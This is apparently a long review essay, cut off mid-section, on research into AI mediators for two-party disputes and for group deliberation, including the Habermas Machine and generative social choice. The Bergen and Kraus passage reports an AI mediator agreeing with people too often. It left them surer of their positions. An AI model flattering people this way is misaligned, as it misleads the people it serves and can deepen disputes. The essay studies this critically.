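A mediator in a real quarrel has to work from what two angry people write to each other, whereas the mediator in the bargaining models receives clear reports and follows a fixed rule. Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing in a chat, and Ben writes that Ana has complained about everything since the day she moved in. Before either writes again, an AI mediator has to read the exchange, decide whether to step in, choose what kind of help to give and write the message.

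*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, by James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, describes a mediator built from two OpenAI models. After each message, the smaller and faster model, GPT-5 mini, rates the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. If the rating is above 7, the larger GPT-5 writes a message, so the disputants wait for the slower model only when it intervenes. The instructions give five reasons to intervene: hostile language, deadlock, a misunderstanding, a demand the other side can't possibly meet, or a request for help.

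The mediator also has to choose what kind of help to offer. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 13 kinds from Canada's Department of Justice, including narrowing the issues, suggesting a break, holding caucuses and proposing a solution. After Ben's remark, a mediator could acknowledge his frustration, ask Ana which complaint matters most to her, or propose that she get quiet nights and he get the parking space. The proposal would save time if the mediator had understood their priorities, but might make the quarrel worse if it hadn't.

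### Knowing when to step in

Language models can distinguish disputes that are going badly from those that are going well. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), replayed 1,782 recorded disputes between two people and had GPT-4 rate the need for a mediator after each exchange. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement. They were also higher when the disputants later reported more frustration. But these averages include the last few messages, when the trouble may have been obvious.

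Models did much worse when they had to name the exact moment to step in. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to write 1,661 conversations between people from different countries. In one, a man from Cyprus and a woman from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. Each clash of values began at a preset turn, and six older models had to say at which turn a mediator should step in. They were right between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with 17% for picking one of the six possible turns at random. Most tended to pick an early turn whatever the conversation contained. Five of the six did worse when asked to reason step by step.

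Lee and colleagues then trained three of the models on conversations of the same kind, and accuracy rose to between 92% and 98%. The models may partly have learned to recognise how quarrels start in text from GPT-4o mini, which would be little help with Ana and Ben. The test is also stricter than mediation requires. The untrained models were off by 1 to 2.5 turns on average, and a mediator who speaks one message too early does not necessarily do harm.

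Intervening promptly doesn't guarantee that a mediator will help, either. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI mediators in simulated disputes. The two that responded fastest when agreement began to slip, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, interrupted often but did the least to bring the parties together.

### Writing the message

AI models write mediation messages that readers like. Tan and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each. For each dispute, GPT-4o and a human each chose one to three kinds of help and wrote a message. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each message rated the AI's better than the human's in 60% of the disputes and equally good in another 24%.

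The AI's choice of what kind of help to give was at least as good as the human one in 62% of disputes, counting ties. Counted the same way, the human choice was at least as good as the AI's in 56%, so the AI's advantage is smaller than it appears from the 62% figure alone.

The people compared with the AI were the researchers themselves, and none had mediation experience. They often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault. In a dispute over an embarrassing photograph, one told the person who had posted it that keeping it online was illegal and that they had to delete it. The researchers also misunderstood the disputes more often than the AI did. Lawrence Kolin, a mediator, blamed this on the lack of trained neutrals when Losey asked him about the study in *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*

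Hale and colleagues found a similar preference among 106 online workers. Each compared an AI's intervention in a recorded dispute with one by an untrained person, without knowing which was which, and 71 preferred the AI's. The judges in both studies were onlookers, and people who are in the dispute themselves may react differently.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) relied even more on AI judges in *From Moderation to Mediation*, their study of online flame wars. They collected 737 hostile threads from Reddit and had 12 models assess each quarrel and write a message to calm it. Other models drafted criteria for each thread, people checked them, and an AI judge scored the results out of 10. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT averaged between 8.2 and 8.4, and smaller open models between 7.8 and 8.2. The judge was Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model than the best ones it was grading, so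 we can't conclude much from such small differences.

Li and colleagues also simulated how the Reddit users would have replied to six of the open models. The simulated replies were less toxic but nearly as argumentative as before. That could be a good result, since people can disagree without insulting each other, but real users might reply differently. The AI messages were longer, harder to read and less likely to ask a question than messages human mediators had written for other threads.

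### A live dispute over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch used their mediator in live disputes between a buyer and a seller. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone apologises.

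The sellers were 164 people recruited online. Each divided 100 points among the issues, much as Ana and Ben did, and could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they had said they wanted. GPT-4o always played the buyer. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because impasses usually happen when a seller answers an angry buyer with anger, and many human buyers don't get angry. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. The human mediators were also online workers, with no professional training.

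| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | none |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a message | 0.24, then 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |

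The AI mediator had the lowest impasse rate, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The groups were so small that the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Compared with having no mediator, the results are compatible with anything from the AI preventing 25 impasses per 100 disputes to it causing 11.

The evidence on emotion is better. Tempers might cool after any heated moment, so Hale and Gratch also ran GPT-5 mini on the disputes that had no mediator and marked where it would have called for one. The sellers' negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, which suggests that the AI's messages were what reduced it in the mediated disputes. However, a language model scored the emotions, and its scores correlated moderately with people's judgments of anger (0.58) and hardly at all with their judgments of fear (0.03).

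The AI's proposals were also far more specific than the human mediators'. For example, it suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both then update their reviews. A typical human mediator told the two sides that they would both have to compromise, which doesn't help them find a trade.

These suggestions may have produced larger joint gains. When the two sides' priorities differed more, giving them more to gain from trades, they earned more total points with the AI than with human mediators. This result was marginal, as a difference this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Hale and Gratch also counted each impasse as zero points, so the higher total could reflect better deals or just more deals.

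In the experiment, the mediators had a great advantage because they could see how both sides had divided their points. With Ana and Ben, this would be like giving the mediator both lists of points before anyone spoke, which would make finding the swap mostly arithmetic. The sellers' preferences were also not very stable. When they stated them again after the dispute, the new order correlated only moderately with the old one (0.58).

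The buyer was also an AI, GPT-4o. Since a deal needs both sides to agree, the experiment partly measured how GPT-4o responds to GPT-5, the mediator. The sellers may have calmed down because the mediator's messages had softened the buyer. GPT-4o also seems to have been an unusually difficult buyer, since more than half of the disputes without a mediator ended without a deal, compared with about one in five when people play both parts in the same story.

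Hale and colleagues had earlier collected 98 disputes over the jersey, each with two human disputants and an untrained human mediator. Agreement was about as common when the mediator spoke (about 81% of disputes) as when the mediator stayed silent (77%). They then worked out when an AI would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closest to the AI's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

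They read this as a sign that an AI would mediate well, but there is a simpler explanation. Calm disputes usually end in agreement anyway, and in a calm dispute neither the person nor the AI speaks, so their timing matches perfectly.

### Asking people what they want

A real mediator has to ask the parties about their priorities. Mediators often start doing this before the first joint session, but in a survey of over 1,000 mediators cited in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 34% had no substantive talks with the parties beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

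To test their AI mediator, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus asked 38 students to imagine a disagreement with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students spent eight to ten minutes preparing with the AI, and 18 did the same with a human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with the human. The AI's typical error in guessing what the students wanted was about a third smaller than the human mediators'.

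The AI also agreed with people too much. About 37% of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points), while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them as less important (down 0.36). If a preparatory talk leaves Ana surer that she is right about the fence, the dispute becomes harder to mediate.

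The AI that checked the mediator's messages rejected only 2.6% of them, probably because a friendly remark doesn't look like a problem on its own. Bergen and Kraus then made the checker stricter and told the mediator to challenge vague answers and to ask what the student would do if the roommates saw things differently. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 17%. Trust rose less than before, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. People may like a mediator less when it stops agreeing with them, but with so few students, the smaller rise could also be chance.

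Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, so we don't know whether the preparation led to better agreements, or whether a mediator could combine several such talks into a good proposal. Bergen and Kraus call the human mediators professional but do not describe their training.

### Disputes that are harder than a refund

Yun and colleagues took 40 disputes from real cases in eight fields and had language models play the parties. They chose only disputes that had ended in impasse three times without a mediator. The mediator could see only the background, the issues and the conversation, not the parties' priorities.

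An AI judge, whose scores closely matched those of two human experts, rated how far the parties agreed at the end, from 0 to 1. The result is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes:

gain = (*S*with − *S*without) / (1 − *S*without)

If the parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed a third of the gap to 1. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4 mini, closed 34% of the gap on average. Most of the eight were small or open models, so the strongest current models might do better.

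The mediators did best in disputes over sales, where they closed 41% of the gap on average, compared with 19% in legal disputes and 17% in disputes inside organisations. The jersey experiments, which involved a quarrel between a buyer and a seller, may therefore have tested close to the easiest kind of dispute for an AI to mediate. Every mediator did worse when both parties were quick to anger. When the parties were out to win, the gain fell by 19 to 64 percentage points, depending on the mediator.

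Simulations are popular partly because real mediation is confidential. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for building theirs, described in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. The simulated parties sometimes reached only a surface-level consensus, as sociological theory would predict. A judge that reads the transcript for signs of agreement might count such a consensus as success.

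### What professional mediators do

The tests look narrow compared with the work that mediators describe. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals who averaged nearly 14 years of experience. All of them first assess whether a case is suitable for mediation, including whether both parties are willing to take part. In an experiment, the participants have already agreed to take part, and nobody has to be turned away.

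Thirteen of the mediators hold caucuses, or private meetings with one side, where they can ask questions that would be embarrassing in front of the other side, such as whether a person can pay what they are offering. The AI mediator in the jersey experiment spoke to people only in a shared chat. Seventeen of the mediators use open questions to find out why people want what they are demanding. One gave the example of a person who insists on a lower room temperature and turns out to be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia, where a list of issues with points attached would include only the room temperature.

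Mediators also disagree about what counts as doing well. Many of the 21 mediators judge their work by how the parties communicate, and one said people sometimes return to work with no written agreement and let the matter go. An experiment that counts deals would record this as a failure. A fall in negative emotion is equally hard to interpret. Hale and Gratch themselves cite a survey in which most mediators said they encourage people to express their emotions freely. If Ana never gets to say how angry she is about the lost sleep, the chat will look calmer, but she may be less willing to settle.

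The AI tends to propose packages, which suits some kinds of mediation better than others. The business and small-claims mediators interviewed were often willing to recommend terms, while those who handled divorces and workplace disputes mostly left solutions to the parties. One mediator said that in one case an AI suggested a settlement figure and the negotiation then stalled around that figure.

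Representatives can also make a mediator's job harder. Several of the mediators had worked with lawyers who behaved as if they were still in court, and one dealt with this by turning to the executives the lawyer represented. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI that would display each side's position on a screen, but they noted that if a lawyer made an extreme demand as a tactic, the AI would show it as a genuine position and make the two sides look further apart than they are.

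Sixteen of the 21 were interested in having an AI assist them during a session without taking over. One thought that an AI could tell people their chances in court were poor, which she felt unable to say herself. She could also imagine supervising AI-led sessions by reading the transcripts and stepping in only when something went wrong.

The experiments so far give her little to go on.

| Study | Who was in dispute | Human mediators | What it measured |
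|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Invented parties, four messages | Researchers with no mediation experience | Readers' ratings |
| Hale and colleagues, 98 disputes | Two people playing roles | Online workers, with no AI taking part | Agreement and satisfaction |
| Hale and Gratch | A person playing a role and an AI | Online workers | Impasse, emotion and points |
| Bergen and Kraus | One person, with imaginary roommates | Mediators whose training is not described | Trust and confidence |
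| Lee and colleagues | AI characters | None | Timing and change of attitude |
| Li and colleagues | Reddit users, with simulated replies | Messages from other threads | AI scores and tone |
| Yun and colleagues | AI characters | None | Agreement, scored by an AI |

None of these studies had an AI mediate between two people, and none followed a settlement to see whether it lasted. Hale and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that researchers would have to put an AI between two human disputants before anyone could say definitely how well it mediates. A convincing test would also need people with a real dispute, because someone playing a seller loses at most $3 by walking away and never meets the buyer again. It would compare the AI with trained mediators and check some months later whether both people were still keeping to the agreement. One of the professionals had a divorce case reopen after a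 year because one spouse had not yet been able to review the agreement with a lawyer and would not sign it.

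## How well does a shared AI find common ground in a group?

Researchers know more about AI mediation in groups than about AI mediation between two people. The main experiments had real people on every side and asked them what they thought of the result. But the task was easier in one respect, because the groups only had to agree on a text. Nobody had to act on the agreement afterwards, such as by paying for a fence or giving up a parking space.

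The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of democracy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Much of the later work builds on or criticizes this study.

### From private opinions to a group statement

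Suppose five residents use the Habermas Machine to discuss whether the city should close their street to cars. They would go through these steps:

1. Each resident privately writes a short opinion. In the experiments, people had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and writes many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the candidates, judging from what that resident wrote.
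4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election, and uses the result to choose which statements to show the residents.
5. The residents rank those statements themselves, and their real votes decide the winner.
6. Each resident privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the residents rank those too. They then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

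Each question takes about 15 minutes. The residents talk only to the mediator, as in a caucus. This stops anyone from dominating the discussion, but it also means the residents can't get to know their neighbours.

The third step uses a single model to predict each resident's ranking from their opinion, so the mediator in effect contains a rough model of each resident. These predictions do part of a representative's job, because they stand in for the resident's votes on dozens of drafts that the resident will never see. Residents then vote themselves, which limits the harm from a wrong prediction, but someone whose opinion the model has misread may find nothing worth voting for.

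According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated election did more than the rest of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The model that predicted participants' rankings was a version of Chinchilla trained on rankings from real participants, and it did better than a much newer general-purpose model without that training. The researchers warn that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and they suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

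A more ambitious use of the same idea has gone badly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes AI agents built from participants' survey answers in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce the opinions in the first survey, and they discounted arguments when told that other participants had made them. Predicting how someone will rank a few paragraphs is probably much easier than predicting how a debate will change their mind.

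### Counting the votes

When a group ranks three or more statements, its majority preferences can contradict each other. Suppose nine residents rank statements A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The group prefers A to B by 6 to 3 and B to C by 7 to 2, but it prefers C to A by 5 to 4. Whichever statement wins, a majority prefers one of the others.

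The Habermas Machine handles such cycles with the Schulze method, which counts indirect victories as well as direct ones. A loses to C directly, but A beats B and B beats C, so there is a path from A to C. The strength of a path is the strength of its weakest victory, which is 6 here.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path the other way |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 |
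| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 |

A has the stronger path against both B and C, so A wins. In effect, the method discards C's victory over A, the narrowest of the three.

The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, and a model that writes 32 candidates will write some. If only first choices counted, A would win with four votes. But adding a close copy of A might split its supporters two and two, and B would win with three. Under the Schulze method, one of the two versions of A still wins.

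An earlier version of the system added up how strongly it expected each person to agree with a statement. Tessler and colleagues point out that this may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings limit the effect of exaggeration, because a resident who hates a statement can only put it last.

### Did people prefer the AI's statements?

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained that person to write group statements and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members read one statement from the human mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

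This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The comparison also left out the critiques, which helped the AI in other tests. In three larger sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some statements came from a version of the system that was not given them. The groups still ranked statements higher when the system had used the critiques.

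Length explains part of the AI's lead over the human mediators. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, and participants tended to prefer longer statements. But participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

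Tessler and colleagues base their case for AI mediation more on speed and scale than on better writing, since the AI wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

### Did the groups become less divided?

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers also asked everyone for their position before and after the discussions. They measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60.

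Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides shifts agreement by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Participants reported no change in their view after 60% of discussions and a move towards the group's opinion after 30%.

To check whether reading other people's opinions would have the same effect without a mediator, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people rate each other's written opinions instead of group statements. Agreement did not change. Their summary describes this as discussants exchanging views directly, which overstates it, since participants could not reply to each other or ask questions. The experiment therefore shows that the mediator had more effect than reading written opinions, but it did not compare the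 mediator with a conversation.

The AI may not have been essential either. In an exploratory analysis, views converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. The benefit may come from any good summary by someone who has heard each person in private.

### What happened to minorities?

A group can also become less divided because its dissenters give in. About 77% of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved more often towards the majority than the minority.

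The researchers then checked whether the statements themselves favoured the majority. They used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal. If the average minority opinion is set at 0 and the average majority opinion at 100, a statement that gave everyone equal weight would be at 71, because minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements were at about 71. The statements revised after the critiques were at about 64, which gives the minority about 36% of the weight, more than its 29% share of the group.

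Critiques therefore gave dissenters more influence over the text than their numbers alone would have. But the measure is rough, since a text's position on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with the writer's own rating of the proposal. The measure also doesn't show whether a statement includes the minority's reasons. A draft could move from 71 to 64 by supporting the street closure a little less firmly, but residents who can't walk far would be helped more by a sentence about how they will get home.

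The result seems to conflict with a suspicion raised by Jarrett and colleagues, who trained AI representatives to write critiques. They suspected that the mediator they used tended to disregard outlying critiques. Both could be right, because being in the minority is different from being an outlier. If two people out of five oppose a closure, they are a minority but hardly outliers, while a supporter of the closure may have a reason that nobody else in the group shares.

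### A representative sample

Most of the participants were online workers. For a final test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. In spring 2023, the recruits met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the online workers had, and agreement within groups rose again.

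Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
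| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. These shifts would be worrying if slanted statements had caused them, because participants might have been persuaded without noticing. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction its members moved, but they could have missed a small effect. All 200 people used the AI mediator, so we don't know whether they would have moved the same way after talking among themselves.

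The sessions also lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If five residents all believe a false rumour about ambulance access, their group statement may repeat it.

Nothing depended on the outcome of these discussions. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision were at stake, and whether trust in the system could survive a political fight. But they cite early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the fact-checks that users of the social network X write together.

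### Several statements instead of one

A search for one statement that everyone can accept may produce one with very little content. Suppose nine residents disagree about closing a street. Three want it closed, three want it closed only at weekends, and three can't walk far and want it left open. Each resident rates four statements by how well they capture his or her view, from 0 (very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally).

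| Statement | Want it closed | Want weekends only | Want it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Close it at weekends | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Keep it open | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Our street should be safe and pleasant for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a ranked vote, the last statement beats each of the others by 6 to 3, so it wins under the Schulze method. The winning statement doesn't mention cars. Tessler and colleagues say their statements for small groups were informative, but a system designed to win endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland ones.

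*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a process that produces several statements, each representing an equal share of the group. With nine residents and three statements, each statement represents three people. The process looks for a statement and three residents such that the least satisfied of the three is as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those three residents aside and repeats the search with the rest. In this example, it would find the first three statements in the table, and every resident would have a statement they rate 6.

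Fish and colleagues prove that this process satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* people share *k* statements, *u* is a person's rating of a statement, and *ω*(*i*) is the statement matched to person *i*. The condition holds if there is no group of people *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* for which all of these are true:

|*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*,  *u_i*(*α*) ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*,  *u_i*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*

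A list breaks this rule if every member of a group large enough to deserve its own statement would rate some missing statement higher than any of them rates the statement they have. For example, replacing "Keep it open" with the bland statement would break the rule. The three residents who can't walk far would all rate "Keep it open" 6, but none of them would have a statement they rate above 4.

The rule covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the method the only one so far with a provable guarantee of representation. But the guarantee protects only groups above a certain size. If only two of the nine residents couldn't walk far, the process could match both to a statement they disliked. With a list of five statements, a view needs the support of a fifth of the population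 to be protected.

The proof also assumes that the AI predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 US residents who had written at length about abortion policy and rated five statements about it. Given a person's answers and four of their ratings, GPT-4o predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The agents in Anthropic's book-swapping experiment were right 61% of the time on a similar test, but they had only a short chat to work from.

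The researchers then used the process to turn the 100 people's views into five statements and tested these on 100 new people. They matched each statement to an equal share of the new group, and 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one chose a rating below "well". In a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) present the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE), a tool for producing such lists of statements.

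Residents may recognise their own views more easily in a list than in a single compromise, but someone still has to decide whether the city should close the street.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Some political theorists think the Habermas Machine is based on a mistaken view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that it makes agreement a necessary output. The process ends with a group statement whatever the participants write, so it can't end with the discovery that their positions are irreconcilable. He argues that this also gets Habermas wrong. On his reading, Habermas, who even calls consensus "unattainable", thinks a real discussion requires people to be open to agreement but not to reach it.

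Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants never have to defend their opinions to each other. The system takes what people want as given and looks for words to satisfy them, while deliberation is supposed to help them work out what they should want. A resident who supports the closure might think again after hearing a neighbour explain how she gets to hospital appointments, but the Habermas Machine may show that resident only a clause about access in an AI-written statement.

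Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whether it is morally inclusive and what idea of rationality it assumes. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the wider enthusiasm for using AI to fix democratic problems.

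The objection about agreement is only partly convincing. A group statement can record that residents agree on slower traffic and disagree on a closure, and Tessler and colleagues count this as common ground. Such a statement could be a useful agenda for the next meeting. Participants can also rate a statement poorly. But the designers trained the system to produce statements that people endorse, so an honest account of a conflict has to compete with vaguer, more agreeable drafts, as in the residents' vote.

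The objection about conversation is harder to answer. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without them. That would matter on a street whose residents will still be neighbors after the decision.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes some repairs. Each draft would have to include a line naming the unresolved conflicts of values. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round, and people with under-represented views would get more challenges. To find out whether someone's contribution had shaped a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without that contribution and compare the two versions. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for testing, so we don't yet know whether people would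 use the challenges or find them tedious.

People can also use AI to prepare for a discussion and then do the talking themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested this on 1,173 people in 391 small groups in the United States. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them towards an answer. Others reflected alone or not at all. The researchers then scored the groups' discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures things like how well people justify their arguments and whether they respect opposing ones.

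Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had not reflected and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen group with no reflection about 59% of the time. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. After talking to the chatbot, people also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them. Much of Palomo Hernández's complaint doesn't apply to this approach, because people still argue with each other and no AI decides what they have in common.

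### From five people to a thousand

The Habermas Machine's groups had at most five members. A human can mediate among five people, so the stronger argument for AI is that it could mediate among two hundred residents or a whole city. A current model can read a thousand short opinions, but nobody can easily check whether the statement it writes represents them faithfully or includes opinions no one expressed.

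Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a large group into virtual tables. For example, a thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, and each stage would be small enough for a person to check.

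This arrangement could lose a view whose holders are spread across many tables. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents need to reach their homes by car, and one of them sits at each table. If every table's statement leaves out its single dissenter, the first round drops a concern that a tenth of the residents share. Under Fish and colleagues' rule, a list of ten statements would have to take account of those 100 people if one statement suited them all. Their process can also work from random samples that don't need to grow with the population, as long as people's preferences follow some pattern.

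Insincere opinions are another risk. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they think, but a resident who is only mildly against the closure might do better by sounding desperate. Ben could work out how to misstate his points under Adjusted Winner, but it is much harder to calculate how a false opinion will change what a language model writes. Tessler and colleagues still expect that some people might learn to manipulate the system after repeated use, and they want researchers to look for such strategies before anyone relies on it.

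People's limited time and attention also restrict how many can take part, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) aims to solve this problem with AI representatives.

### Would people take part?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements and usually said they liked the process, but they had already agreed to join a study. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany whether they would want to take part at all. Each person read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The description attributed three of the tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to humans.

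When AI performed the task, people were 0.30 points less interested in taking part and expected the discussion to be 0.29 points worse. These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. But AI sceptics were considerably more reluctant, while people who saw many benefits and few risks in AI had little or no objection.

The respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised arguments or combined opinions, as the Habermas Machine does. They were fairly relaxed about AI fact-checking, which the Habermas Machine doesn't do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising, because they consider AI better suited to processing arguments than to checking facts.

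The respondents had only read descriptions of such a system, and some might change their minds after trying one. Attitudes to AI may also have shifted since the survey in February 2025. But most people invited to a real discussion would also have no experience of AI mediation when they decided whether to join. If the sceptics decline, the mediator can weigh only the opinions of those who accept. Organisers might not notice that sceptics are missing, because they usually balance a group by characteristics such as age and region, and a group can match the population on these while containing very few people who distrust AI.

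## What happens when the two arrangements are compared or combined?

Most researchers have studied one arrangement at a time, with different people, disputes and models, so it is hard to tell from their results which works better. A few have tried something like both on the same task. Others have combined them, for example by letting people's representatives vote on a mediator's drafts.

### Two bots or one summary

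The most direct comparison was an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which couples with a disagreement either watched two chatbots argue about it, one for each partner, or read a summary by a single neutral chatbot. OwnYourAI's *Two Bots, One Couple*, a software vendor's account of the research, gives these average ratings.

| Rating | Two representatives | One mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.1 | 5.6 |
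| Feeling excluded | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Motivation to repair things | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Sense of having an ally | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Threat to the relationship's boundaries | 4.3 | 2.9 |

These differences are large. The smallest, in motivation to repair things, is about one standard deviation, which would barely reach statistical significance with ten independent people in each condition. But OwnYourAI doesn't report how many people took part or what tests the researchers ran, and two partners who watch the same exchange are not independent.

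The participants' remarks help explain the ratings. One man rooted for his bot and felt he finally had "an ally who understood me". Another participant saw their own side in the bot's words and wondered, "Do I really sound that rigid?" A third thought the bot had represented them accurately but still "felt like a spectator to my own relationship".

That last complaint, about feeling excluded, may have little to do with whether the AI was loyal or neutral. The two bots negotiated with each other, while the mediator's summary gave the couple something to discuss, and people feel less excluded when they do the talking. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask couples to read the bots' argument and then talk, or have a mediator work out a complete settlement without the couple's involvement.

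The fairness ratings have a similar problem. Participants found the mediator fairer because it treated both sides symmetrically, whereas one bot could make the result unfair by conceding too quickly. Better bots might concede less readily. Participants also wanted to delegate only low-stakes practical matters, and only if both partners agreed. Ana and Ben might care less about these limits, since neighbours can settle who pays for a fence without discussing their feelings, and might prefer not to discuss them.

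### Private helpers or a shared one

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison much better, although their AI helpers did not bargain. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member saw six ratings for each candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that only that member saw. Each member's ratings made a different candidate look best, so the group had to pool its private information to find the right one.

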